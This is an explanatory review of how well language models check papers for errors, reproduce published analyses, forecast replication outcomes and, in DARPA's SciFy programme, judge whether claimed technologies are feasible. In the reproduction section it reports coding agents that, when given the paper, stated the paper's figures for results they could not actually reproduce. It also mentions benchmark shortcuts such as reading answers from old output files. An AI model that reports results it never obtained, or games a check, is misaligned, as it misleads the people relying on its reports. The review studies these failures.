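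A checker that flags nearly every paper can be right if nearly every paper contains a small mistake, and most of the confirmed mistakes were small. The researchers judged 86 of them to be potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or seriously confuse a reader. Counting only those, the checker's precision was 86 out of 316, or 27%. Precision may be even lower for papers in general, because the sample consisted of 60 papers in which the checker had already reported a substantive mistake. The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, so an independent check would be useful. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

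Son and colleagues counted every flag as false unless it matched an error that the authors had admitted, which partly explains o3's 6.1%. The effect may be small, though. Experts checked the flags on a few of the papers and found only one genuine error that the authors had not admitted, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Other flags were misreadings. For example, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, when one was measured before mixing and the other after.

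Zubeldia and colleagues did the opposite and counted a flag as false only if it was clearly wrong. For most of the 12 systems, fewer than 10% of flags on papers without planted errors were false by this standard. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 such astrophysics papers, and only three were clearly false. The true rates are probably higher, because the procedure set aside vague complaints before judging and relied largely on other language models as judges. Even under this procedure, flags about mathematics were false much more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% of them were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers. Automatic grading of proofs written in ordinary mathematical language has similar trouble.

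### What conferences and journals have done

The largest trial so far was at AAAI-26, where AI reviews supplemented human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews cost less than a dollar each and took less than a day to produce. They contained no score or recommendation.

Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human reviews at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Of the reviewers and committee members, 14% said that an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

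Two other conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning), offered PAT to authors before they submitted but did not use it in reviewing. The tool checked more than 4,700 papers across the two conferences. Of the authors who answered Google's survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a problem in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the ICML figure is higher because the mathematics in its papers may be less rigorous. At ICML, 31% of respondents ran new experiments as a result of using PAT.

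Journals have started using automated checkers more recently. In August 2026, Rousseau told members of the American Economic Association that its journals would use Refine, a commercial checker (*Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, 2026). The journals will run it only on papers for which editors have requested a revision or are seriously considering requesting one. Litvak notes that the Econometric Society has joined the same partnership. In Litvak's test, Refine caught 57 of the 100 planted errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 at 30 cents per paper. However, Refine caught the most errors that no other system found.

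### Is a flag only a question?

People who build and use these tools respond to the problem of false alarms by saying that a flag is a question for the author, not a verdict on the paper. The American Economic Association, for example, encourages authors to address only the suggestions they find useful. An author who knows the paper well can often dismiss a mistaken flag in a minute, and a single correct one can save a paper. One STOC author reported "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight pages of new material to fix.

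The surveys support this defence. Only 56% of the STOC respondents said PAT's feedback was mostly or entirely factual, yet 97% wanted to use it again. Authors seem willing to accept many false alarms to find an occasional real error. The surveys may overstate their enthusiasm, because the two conferences together produced only 857 responses and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

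Checking a model's comments takes time. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, about 51 per paper, though the papers contained only 71 planted errors in total. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. At five minutes each, 51 comments would take more than four hours to check. An author might accept that before submission, but a volunteer with several papers to review is unlikely to. Running a checker repeatedly to find more errors makes the problem worse. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error each time. Someone would have to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find, on average, one critical error.

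The defence also depends on authors answering the questions well. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where users upvoted 407 comments and downvoted 283. A language model sorted the downvotes by their likely reason, labelling 109 of the comments as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. Some of those 63 were minor, but an author who has spent months on a proof is not neutral about whether it has a gap.

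Bianchi and colleagues used their checker's flags, without asking the papers' authors about them, to estimate that the average paper at NeurIPS, another AI conference, had 3.8 mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. The increase remained when they looked only at the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain it. But the comparison is valid only if the checker finds real mistakes and raises false alarms at about the same rates in every year's papers.

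False alarms would do the most harm if editors used flags to reject papers automatically. With the example checker and a base rate of 5%, about three-quarters of the rejected papers would be sound. The American Economic Association has ruled out automatic rejection for now, and will not use Refine to screen submissions en masse or to judge a paper's importance.

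## Can a language model rerun a study and get the same result?

An error checker that reads only the paper can't determine whether the reported numbers follow from the data. Someone has to rerun the analysis to find out.

### How often people succeed

The best evidence on how often people can rerun a study and get the same result comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), the programme whose robustness checks appeared in the first section. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it to find out how well people and machines can judge the credibility of published findings. It began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026. Its 865 researchers took claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018.

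According to the Center for Open Science, data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that SCORE examined for reproducibility. Analysts tested 143 papers and reproduced 74% of them at least approximately and 54% precisely. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, defines a result as precisely reproduced if every statistic matches, including the sample size and the p-value. A result is approximately reproduced if every statistic is within 15% of the printed one and every p-value is within 0.05.

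Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. These figures come from the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, which counts 145 papers and has slightly lower totals:

| What the analysts had | Papers | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 88% | 75% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 73% | 43% |
| Only the sources needed to rebuild the dataset | 40 | 38% | 11% |

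The robustness checks measured results in Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a d of 0.05 is a difference of 0.75 mmHg. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Agreement on the conclusion was more common, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% finding no clear effect, and 2% finding an effect in the opposite direction. A model that gets a different number from the one in the original paper has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

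### Running the authors' code

When authors share their code, much of the work in rerunning a study is getting old software to run. Coding agents, language models that can run programs and respond to error messages, have become good at this. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1% right and gave no answer to 17.8%, sometimes because a package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the author's computer.

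Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found even higher scores on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a benchmark of code from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. One agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one. In the original version, 20 of the 45 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an old output file instead of running the code. The team also ran a small randomised experiment, in which working with an agent more than halved the time people needed to reproduce a result.

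Both benchmarks consist almost entirely of results that people had already reproduced, so their scores measure how well agents run working code, not how much of the literature could be reproduced.

### Reanalysing the data without the code

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which the model had to write the analysis itself. They used 180 studies from SCORE, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the main model. For each study, they gave the model the dataset, the full text of the paper and one claim in plain language. They told it to choose one reasonable analysis, run it on the data and not copy any statistic from the paper.

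The model returned a test statistic and a description of its choices, such as which people it had included and what it had controlled for. It also chose one of three conclusions: the same as the original study, no clear effect, or the opposite effect. The researchers ran the model five separate times on each study. They converted the test statistics to Cohen's d, averaged the five effect sizes, and took the majority conclusion.

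In 11 studies, no run produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, Claude reached the original conclusion 80% of the time. Its effect size was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 came within 0.05 somewhat more often (34% and 31%) and matched the original conclusion about as often.

The 80% is weaker evidence than it sounds. A program that ignored the data and always answered "same conclusion" would score 100%, because the reference answer is whatever the authors concluded. The effect sizes are more informative because a model can't match them by always giving the same answer.

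The low figure for effect sizes may partly reflect the data used. When the original data were unavailable, Holtdirk and colleagues used data from a replication attempt. A correct analysis of new data can give a different effect, and SCORE's replications usually found smaller ones. For those studies, a mismatch may be due more to the original finding than to the model.

The comparison with people avoids most of this problem. It covers 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, and the original data were available for most of them.

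| 82 studies with human reanalyses | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

By subtraction, Claude matched the conclusion in only about two-thirds of the other 87 studies and came within 0.05 in about 9%.

The table doesn't show that Claude was more accurate than the human analysts. They were free to choose any analysis they could defend, and many deliberately chose their own approach. If some of the original findings were fragile, an analyst who disagreed with them may have been right.

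### Why does the model agree with the paper?

The model did about as well with much less information, which makes it harder to tell what it was doing. With only the abstract, it came within 0.05 of the original effect in 22% of studies, compared with 24% when it had the whole paper. Removing just the methods section, which describes the analysis, made no difference.

Second, across the 82 studies, its estimates correlated more strongly with the published effects (0.46) than with the average estimates from the human reanalyses (0.11), where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. With so few studies, the second correlation is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3.

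One possible explanation is that the model remembered the results, since the papers came out years before its training ended. Holtdirk and colleagues tested this by asking for the effect sizes without providing the data. Claude said it knew 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published one. That makes word-for-word recall unlikely, though a vaguer familiarity with the papers could still have helped the model pick the published analysis.

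Another is anchoring, where the model is given the expected result and picks an analysis that produces it. The abstract-only test makes it unlikely that the model depended on numbers from the paper's tables. However, every version of the experiment gave the model the original claim, including the direction of the effect, and one of its three possible answers was "same conclusion as original study". When the researchers told the model to be supportive or sceptical, agreement with the original conclusion changed only a little, to 82% and 77% respectively.

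Alizadeh and colleagues found clearer signs of anchoring. Ten of their tasks were missing some of the data or code, so the right answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. Without the paper, Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time. When they had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because they tended to report the paper's number. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the failure is serious, because a checker that made it would approve results it had never reproduced.

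Another, innocent explanation is that a claim and a dataset often suggest one obvious analysis, which the authors and the model may both have chosen. The methods section would then add little, and the model would agree more with the authors than with analysts who chose a different approach. Holtdirk and colleagues favour a similar explanation. If they are right, the model may be a useful check on reproducibility but a poor one on robustness, because repeating the obvious analysis five times doesn't show whether the finding holds under a different one. However, they also report that the model's estimates varied across runs roughly as much as estimates varied among human analysts.

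Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could change the published effect in the copy of the paper that the model reads. If the model's estimate moved towards the false number, it would be anchoring. They could also repeat the test on studies published after the model's knowledge cutoff, which it can't have memorized. If neither change made a difference, the obvious-analysis explanation would be the most likely.

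*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to the second experiment that also hid the results. One model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out every number in the results tables. A separate agent then had to fill in the numbers using the description and the data. In an earlier version, agents could see the results and often copied them.

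The 48 papers were from economics and political science, and people had already reproduced all of them. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original, a common margin for sampling error. In a separate test on ten papers, two other agents did no worse on the five that had appeared after the cutoff.

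Agents can recover many published results without seeing them, and memory is probably not the main reason. This shows that hiding the results is practical, but it doesn't settle what happened in the SCORE studies, which used a different model, different papers and different instructions.

Kohler and colleagues also found that single runs are unreliable. When they ran the same agent again on the same paper, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients moved by more than 1.96 standard errors. They traced the largest share of errors to gaps in the papers. One paper didn't explain how the dataset recorded political parties, and one agent assumed that 100 meant Democrats when the correct code was 200.

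### Starting from scratch

Some benchmarks leave more of the work to the agent. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) used 39 SCORE replications, 20 that had met their criteria for success and 19 that had not. An agent reads the paper, searches the web for new data, plans and runs an analysis, and decides whether the result meets the criteria. GPT-5 agreed with the human replicators on 77% of the claims, o3 on 67%, and GPT-5-mini on 49%, which is no better than guessing.

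After the search stage, the benchmark gives the agent the data that the human team used, and in the main test it also provides code, so the 77% doesn't mean that GPT-5 could replicate studies on its own. GPT-5 did badly at the search itself. For the 19 studies with data on the web, it found at least one of the right sources in 63% of cases and all of them in 16%. Nguyen, Soós and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may search better.

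Machine learning is a more convenient field for this kind of test, because the experiments run entirely on computers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference without using the authors' code. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must submit a program that produces the results. The program runs again on a fresh machine, so an agent can't pass off numbers it typed in as the output of an experiment.

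A language model then grades the submission against a list of requirements, which the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements in total. Some concern the code, some whether an experiment ran, and some whether the results match. The score is a weighted share of the requirements met, so an agent can score 20% without reproducing any results.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, with 21.0%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of their three attempts per paper. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour.

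Scores have risen somewhat since then. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 33.7% for their own system, in which several agents keep their plans and logs in shared files. They used a different model as the grader, so part of the increase from 2025 may come from the grading.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. For each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the agent had to reproduce one central result, chosen in advance, within a set tolerance. The best success rate was 41% when the authors had released code, data and the trained model, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code. Like the human analysts in SCORE, the agents did better when authors had shared more.

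Even the 41% is far below the scores on CORE-Bench. One reason is that the designers of CORE-Bench kept only papers whose code they could run. Another is that Salunkhe and colleagues tested four relatively cheap models rather than the strongest available. The agents also gave up early, using on average only 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts. For comparison, the team cites a human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without the authors' code.

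The strongest recent models still often fail to reproduce results in other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, describes 93 tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics that require an agent to operate specialised simulation software. The ten systems tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The highest average score was 59%, but no system fully reproduced more than 13 of the tasks, and all ten failed on 71. Experts had built a working solution for every task, so the results were reproducible. In these fields, a simulation can run without errors and give plausible numbers while modelling the wrong physical system.

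### What a rerun can show

Rerunning the water trial's analysis could settle whether its p-value of 0.01 compares the two groups. It couldn't show that one extra glass a day has any effect, because nobody in the trial tested that dose. It also wouldn't expose invented data, because the same analysis of the same data gives the same result whether or not the data are real.

A reproducible result can also fail in new data. The SCORE programme tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with about half. It found only weak relationships between its measures of credibility.

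Failed reruns are harder to interpret. The authors or the agent may have made a mistake, the paper may leave out a detail, or the agent may have chosen a different but equally good analysis. An editor who treated every effect size more than 0.05 from the original as a failure would flag 60% of the 82 studies using Claude's estimates and 72% using the human ones, but few people would conclude that most of those papers are wrong. Claude's description of its choices is more useful to the editor than the mismatch itself, because it shows where the two analyses differ.

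If journals adopt these checks, they should hide the published results from the agent whenever they can. Holtdirk and colleagues point to two further risks. Authors might write their papers to pass the automated check instead of improving the analysis. Researchers could also use the same agents to try hundreds of analyses before submission and report only the one that gives the result they want, and that result would reproduce perfectly.

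## Can a machine predict which findings will replicate?

A replication needs new data, which can take months and a lot of money to collect, so SCORE also tested whether people or machines could forecast the result. The New York Times (2026) reported that Adam Russell, who proposed the programme at DARPA, wanted something like a credit score for science. A government could then see whether a finding was reliable enough to base a policy on.

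### What the forecasters had to predict

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims, all of them positive results, from 164 papers. The researchers counted a replication as successful if it was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By this criterion, 49% of the papers replicated. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

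The effects were also much smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

The replication rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The most lenient criterion combines the new data with the original data, which already favoured the claim. López-Nicolás (2026) used simulations in *Evaluation of replication success* to test such criteria at the sample sizes typical of SCORE. With one original study and one replication, none of the criteria reliably showed whether a finding had replicated.

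Chance limits how well any forecaster can do. A replication can fail by bad luck even when the effect is real, and a forecaster who predicted success then gets a bad score.

### How well people do

Two teams collected human forecasts for SCORE. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts tied to replication outcomes, and the organisers treated each final price as the probability of replication. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and the organisers combined the members' estimates mathematically.

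*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with 37 replications. Accuracy varied with the method of calculation, with a median of about 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science quotes the top of each range, 76% and 78%. With only 37 replications, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

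People without specialist training can also predict, to some extent, which findings will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology judged whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. Much of the useful information may therefore be in the original statistics, which a machine can read easily.

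### Early optimism about machines

Work published before SCORE reported its results suggested that machines could match the human forecasters. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four replication projects, using basic facts about each study, such as its sample size and effect size. The models were right 70% of the time on studies held back from training, about as often as prediction markets. This accuracy is less impressive if most of the findings failed to replicate. In one well-known project, only 39 of 100 psychology findings replicated, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 61% of the time.

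In 2023, Youyou and colleagues tried to predict replication from a paper's wording. They trained a model on the text of 388 studies that had been tested for replication, then used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found duplicate papers in the training data. They also found that the scores correlated with the papers' writing style, which has no effect on whether a finding is true.

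*ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* adds two objections. First, the 14,000 papers came from different journals and subfields than the 388, and a model's accuracy can change a lot when the data change. Youyou and colleagues had checked that a model trained on one subfield worked on another, but all of their training papers had been important enough for someone to replicate. Second, if a model relies on style, authors could game it by rewording their papers.

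### SCORE's three machines

SCORE funded three automated systems, and each took a different approach.

Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, is a prediction market in which all the traders are programs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of it. The software first reduces each claim and its paper to 41 features, including the reported statistics and facts about the authors and the journal. Each trader represents one past study with a known replication result. It buys contracts only on papers with features similar to its own study's, betting that they will have the same replication result. Each purchase moves the price, and the closing price is the forecast. During training, traders that make money are copied with slight changes.

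MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, builds a large network of scientific claims. It adds details from the articles and data on co-authorship and citations (MACRO-SCORE, *Scoring Scientific Research*). A+, from Two Six Technologies, extracts information from a paper's text and maps the structure of its argument.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that none of the three systems could separate the claims that replicated from those that did not, although their scores matched the distribution of human judgments modestly well. One reason may be that the developers had few replication outcomes to work with and designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. Systems designed this way can repeat the experts' mistakes as well as make new ones.

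### What goes into a Brier score

SCORE's successor was a public competition that ranked forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for a successful replication, 0 for a failure). When a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on p, the share of claims that replicate. It equals p × (1 − p), which is the score a forecaster would get by giving p as the forecast for every claim. Uncertainty is 0.25 when half the claims replicate and barely lower, at 0.2475, when 55% do. At 90% it is only 0.09, because predicting that a claim will replicate is then right 90% of the time.

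Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the claims that replicate from those that don't. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed replication rates. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each claim in a group an 80% chance of replicating, about 80% of them should replicate.

For example, suppose a forecaster scores ten claims, five of which replicate:

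| Forecast | Claims | Replicated | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The uncertainty is 0.25. Both groups' rates are 10 points from the overall rate of 50%, so the resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. The first forecast is 20 points too high, which gives 0.2² = 0.04, and the second is exactly right, which gives 0. The calibration error is the average of the two, or 0.02. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.26.

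This forecaster can tell the better claims from the worse ones, yet scores worse than someone who forecasts 50% every time. If it had forecast 60% instead of 80% for the first group, its score would have been 0.24.

### Three rounds of the challenge

In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams could use any automated method, including language models, to predict whether research claims would replicate. They received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, they received the sentence reporting the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people feel more pressed for time when they perceive more conflict between their goals. The outcomes for the new claims were unpublished, so the teams couldn't look them up.

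| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of forecasts | – | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, every team scored better than random numbers, which average about 0.33 and are very easy to beat. The forecasts contained almost no information about which claims would replicate, since about half did whether a team had given them a high or a low probability.

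The Center then released the first-round outcomes for training. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, the organisers report that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The forecasts for claims that replicated still overlapped a lot with those for claims that failed. The former centred on a little under 0.6 and the latter on 0.5, according to the Center for Open Science.

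The third round used claims from another programme, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Seven of the 15 teams did worse than 0.25, some by a wide margin. The top and bottom forecasts were far apart, so the teams could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones. The main problem seems to have been calibration. Claims given the highest probabilities replicated much less often than forecast, as in the example above.

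The Center for Open Science offers three possible explanations for the decline. Teams had trained on claims that replicated more often, so their forecasts may have been about ten points too high overall. The claims also came from a different project. And with only 41 claims, some of the decline may be chance.

The first explanation can account for only part of the decline. Forecasts that are all ten points too high add 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score. That could raise a team's score from 0.245 to 0.255 but would not produce a very bad score.

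Chance could have a larger effect. If a forecaster always gives either 30% or 70%, each claim adds either 0.09 or 0.49 to the total, so over 41 claims luck alone typically moves the average by about 0.03. Many teams' scores could differ from 0.25 by less than that. The top fifth of a team's forecasts also contains only about eight claims, so one different outcome would change that team's rate by 12 percentage points.

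The change of project may be the main reason for the drop on health behaviour. The big improvement came when teams could train on SCORE outcomes and then forecast other SCORE claims. If some of what they learned was specific to SCORE, their forecasts would probably be worse on health behaviour, which would fit the earlier criticism of text-based models. A larger third round would have tested this better.

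All of these results also slightly overstate how accurate the forecasts would be in practice, because each team could submit several sets and the Center's comparison uses the best one. A real user would have to choose a set before knowing the outcomes. The Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published one by early December.

### Is a p-value enough?

A forecast of 50% for every claim is a weak baseline. A better baseline would use the original p-value, which the teams had for many of the claims.

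Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, built a replication forecast. Suppose a study finds an effect that only just reaches p = 0.05. If the true effect were equal to the estimate, a new study of the same size would have a 50% chance of reaching significance, because its estimate would be as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. The real chance is lower because estimates that just reach the threshold are usually too high, since many of them come from small effects and lucky samples.

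To work out how much lower, Vu and Faridani used the published test statistics in a field to estimate how large its true effects tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. They then averaged the chance of a successful replication over all the true effects that could have produced a given p-value:

| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Social science experiments |
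|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |

These figures are for replications of the same size as the original. Real replications are often larger and succeed more often, so Vu and Faridani adjusted for sample size before testing their forecasts on 70 past replications. They compared the results with prediction markets in which researchers had bet on the same studies:

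| Brier score | Economics | Psychology | Social science | All, with equal weight for each field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-value model | 0.188 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.216 |
| Prediction markets | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.190 | 0.220 |

The overall difference is too small to show that the model is better than the markets. But the model did about as well without any information about the topic, authors or experimental design. Teams in the challenge should have to beat a model like this on the same claims before anyone credits their systems with understanding a paper. Vu and Faridani tested their model only on older projects, so its score can't be compared directly with the teams' scores.

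*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) starts from many studies of the same question instead of one, using a meta-analysis to combine their results into a single estimate. These estimates differ from the results of large preregistered replications in a consistent direction, so a forecaster can correct for the difference.

### Do people and machines do better together?

In 2023, Chakravorti and colleagues tested markets in which 97 researchers traded alongside programs trained on 402 past replications. The markets covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The team also ran markets with only programs for all 30 claims and markets with only people for 15 of them.

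The published prices suggest that neither the mixed markets nor the programs alone predicted replication much better than always saying 50%. Their Brier scores work out at 0.246 and 0.249, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. The programs alone predicted success for all 30 claims, with prices between 0.61 and 0.76, but only 17 replicated. The mixed markets had a lower average error than the programs alone in four of the six fields, and Chakravorti and colleagues see this as support for combining people and machines.

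On the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered, people alone scored 0.244, the mixed markets 0.258 and the programs 0.262. With so few claims, these differences could easily be chance, but they don't suggest that adding the programs helped the people. The experiment is also old, so it is weak evidence of what researchers could do with a current language model, which can read the paper and discuss its design.

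### How accurate would be accurate enough?

The Center for Open Science says models should consistently score below 0.20 before automated prediction can be a workable way to evaluate research. A score of 0.20 is 20% lower than the score from always predicting 50%. If half of all claims replicate, a well-calibrated forecaster who sorts them into two equal groups would score 0.20 when about 72% of one group and 28% of the other replicate.

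This forecast would help a funder decide what to replicate first. A funder looking for claims that don't hold up would find about 72 by replicating 100 findings from the weaker group, but would need about 144 replications to find as many by choosing at random. A journal should not reject papers on the same forecast, because 28 of every 100 rejected findings would have replicated.

The target also makes sense only when about half of the claims replicate. In a field where 90% do, a forecaster who always predicted 90% would score 0.09 without identifying any weak papers. Scores in such a field should be compared with the uncertainty rather than a fixed number.

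Some forecasts have already scored below 0.20, including the p-value model in economics and the prediction markets in social science. But each of those results covers about 20 studies at most, and neither method scored that low in the other fields. Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times in April 2026 that machine prediction was picking up some signal but "would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own". The results of the third round, a few months later, give little reason to disagree with him.

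More data might help, since models have only a few hundred replication outcomes to learn from. New experiments are more plentiful. In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes for its pilot, models will forecast the results of randomised trials from the plans that researchers wrote beforehand. Forecasting a new trial differs from forecasting a replication because there is no earlier result, so a model can't rely on a p-value and would need some knowledge of the subject to do well.

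## Can a machine judge whether a claimed technology is feasible?

Claims about new technology, like forecasts of new trials, often have no earlier result to build on. In late 2022, Chinese researchers claimed that the fairly basic quantum computers of the time could, in theory, break widely used encryption. According to Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*, some experts were sceptical, but the claim raised fears that China had overtaken the United States. A government may have to decide how seriously to take such a claim long before anyone can test it.

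### DARPA's SciFy programme

In March 2024, DARPA invited proposals for a programme called Scientific Feasibility, or SciFy, to automate part of this judgement. The call, DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), gives two main reasons: false claims about a country's capabilities can mislead other governments, and language models can produce inaccurate but convincing science very quickly. Erica Briscoe, who manages SciFy, told Scientific American that the agency also wants to know how rivals might reach capabilities they don't have yet.

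SciFy systems are supposed to split a claim into parts and check each one. Scientific American gives the example of a country that claims to have self-repairing armour. The armour would have to stay solid in both the jungle and the Arctic. If a simulation shows that the material would be liquid on a hot day, the claim is infeasible, even if its other parts look plausible.

Splitting a claim into parts works better for rejecting it than for accepting it. One unachievable part is enough to reject a claim, but a claim is feasible only if every part is achievable and the parts work together. If a claim has five independent parts, each with a 90% chance of being achievable, the chance that all five are achievable is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A system can also overlook a part when it splits the claim, which makes a favourable verdict unreliable. DARPA therefore asks for a judgement on the whole technology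 as well as on its parts.

The programme lasts 32 months and has three stages, called sprints, each in a different field. Systems rate each claim from −2 (extremely likely to be infeasible) to +2 (extremely likely to be feasible), and DARPA compares the ratings with those of human experts. The call set these goals:

| Sprint | Test in month | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | Correctness and completeness of the reasoning |
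|---|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 12 | 0.4 | 80% |
| AI | 22 | 0.6 | 90% |
| Quantum computing | 32 | 0.8 | 95% |

At each stage, the teams also have to beat the best existing AI systems. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and DARPA evaluate the teams.

### FARSCAPE, from claim to score

One of the SciFy systems is FARSCAPE, which Clayton Kerce and colleagues are building at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI). In the first sprint, the teams had to judge the claim that fluorine-containing additives in a liquid electrolyte let lithium-ion batteries cycle at up to 10 volts. Ordinary lithium-ion cells charge to a little over 4 volts. GTRI's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026) describes how FARSCAPE handles a claim:

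1. A user enters the claim.
2. FARSCAPE splits it into smaller claims. For the battery, these might be that some electrode material works at 10 volts, that the electrolyte doesn't break down at that voltage, and that the cell survives repeated charging.
3. Up to 16 agents work on the smaller claims in parallel. They search the literature, test the claims against established physics and build formal chains of reasoning.
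4. A "Main Agent" criticises what the other agents found, rechecks the evidence and tries to resolve contradictions. It then combines everything into a judgement of feasibility, with a level of confidence. A human analyst can inspect the agents' work, challenge it or redirect them.
5. FARSCAPE returns a score between "highly infeasible" and "highly feasible", with its reasoning, its main sources and the questions it couldn't resolve.

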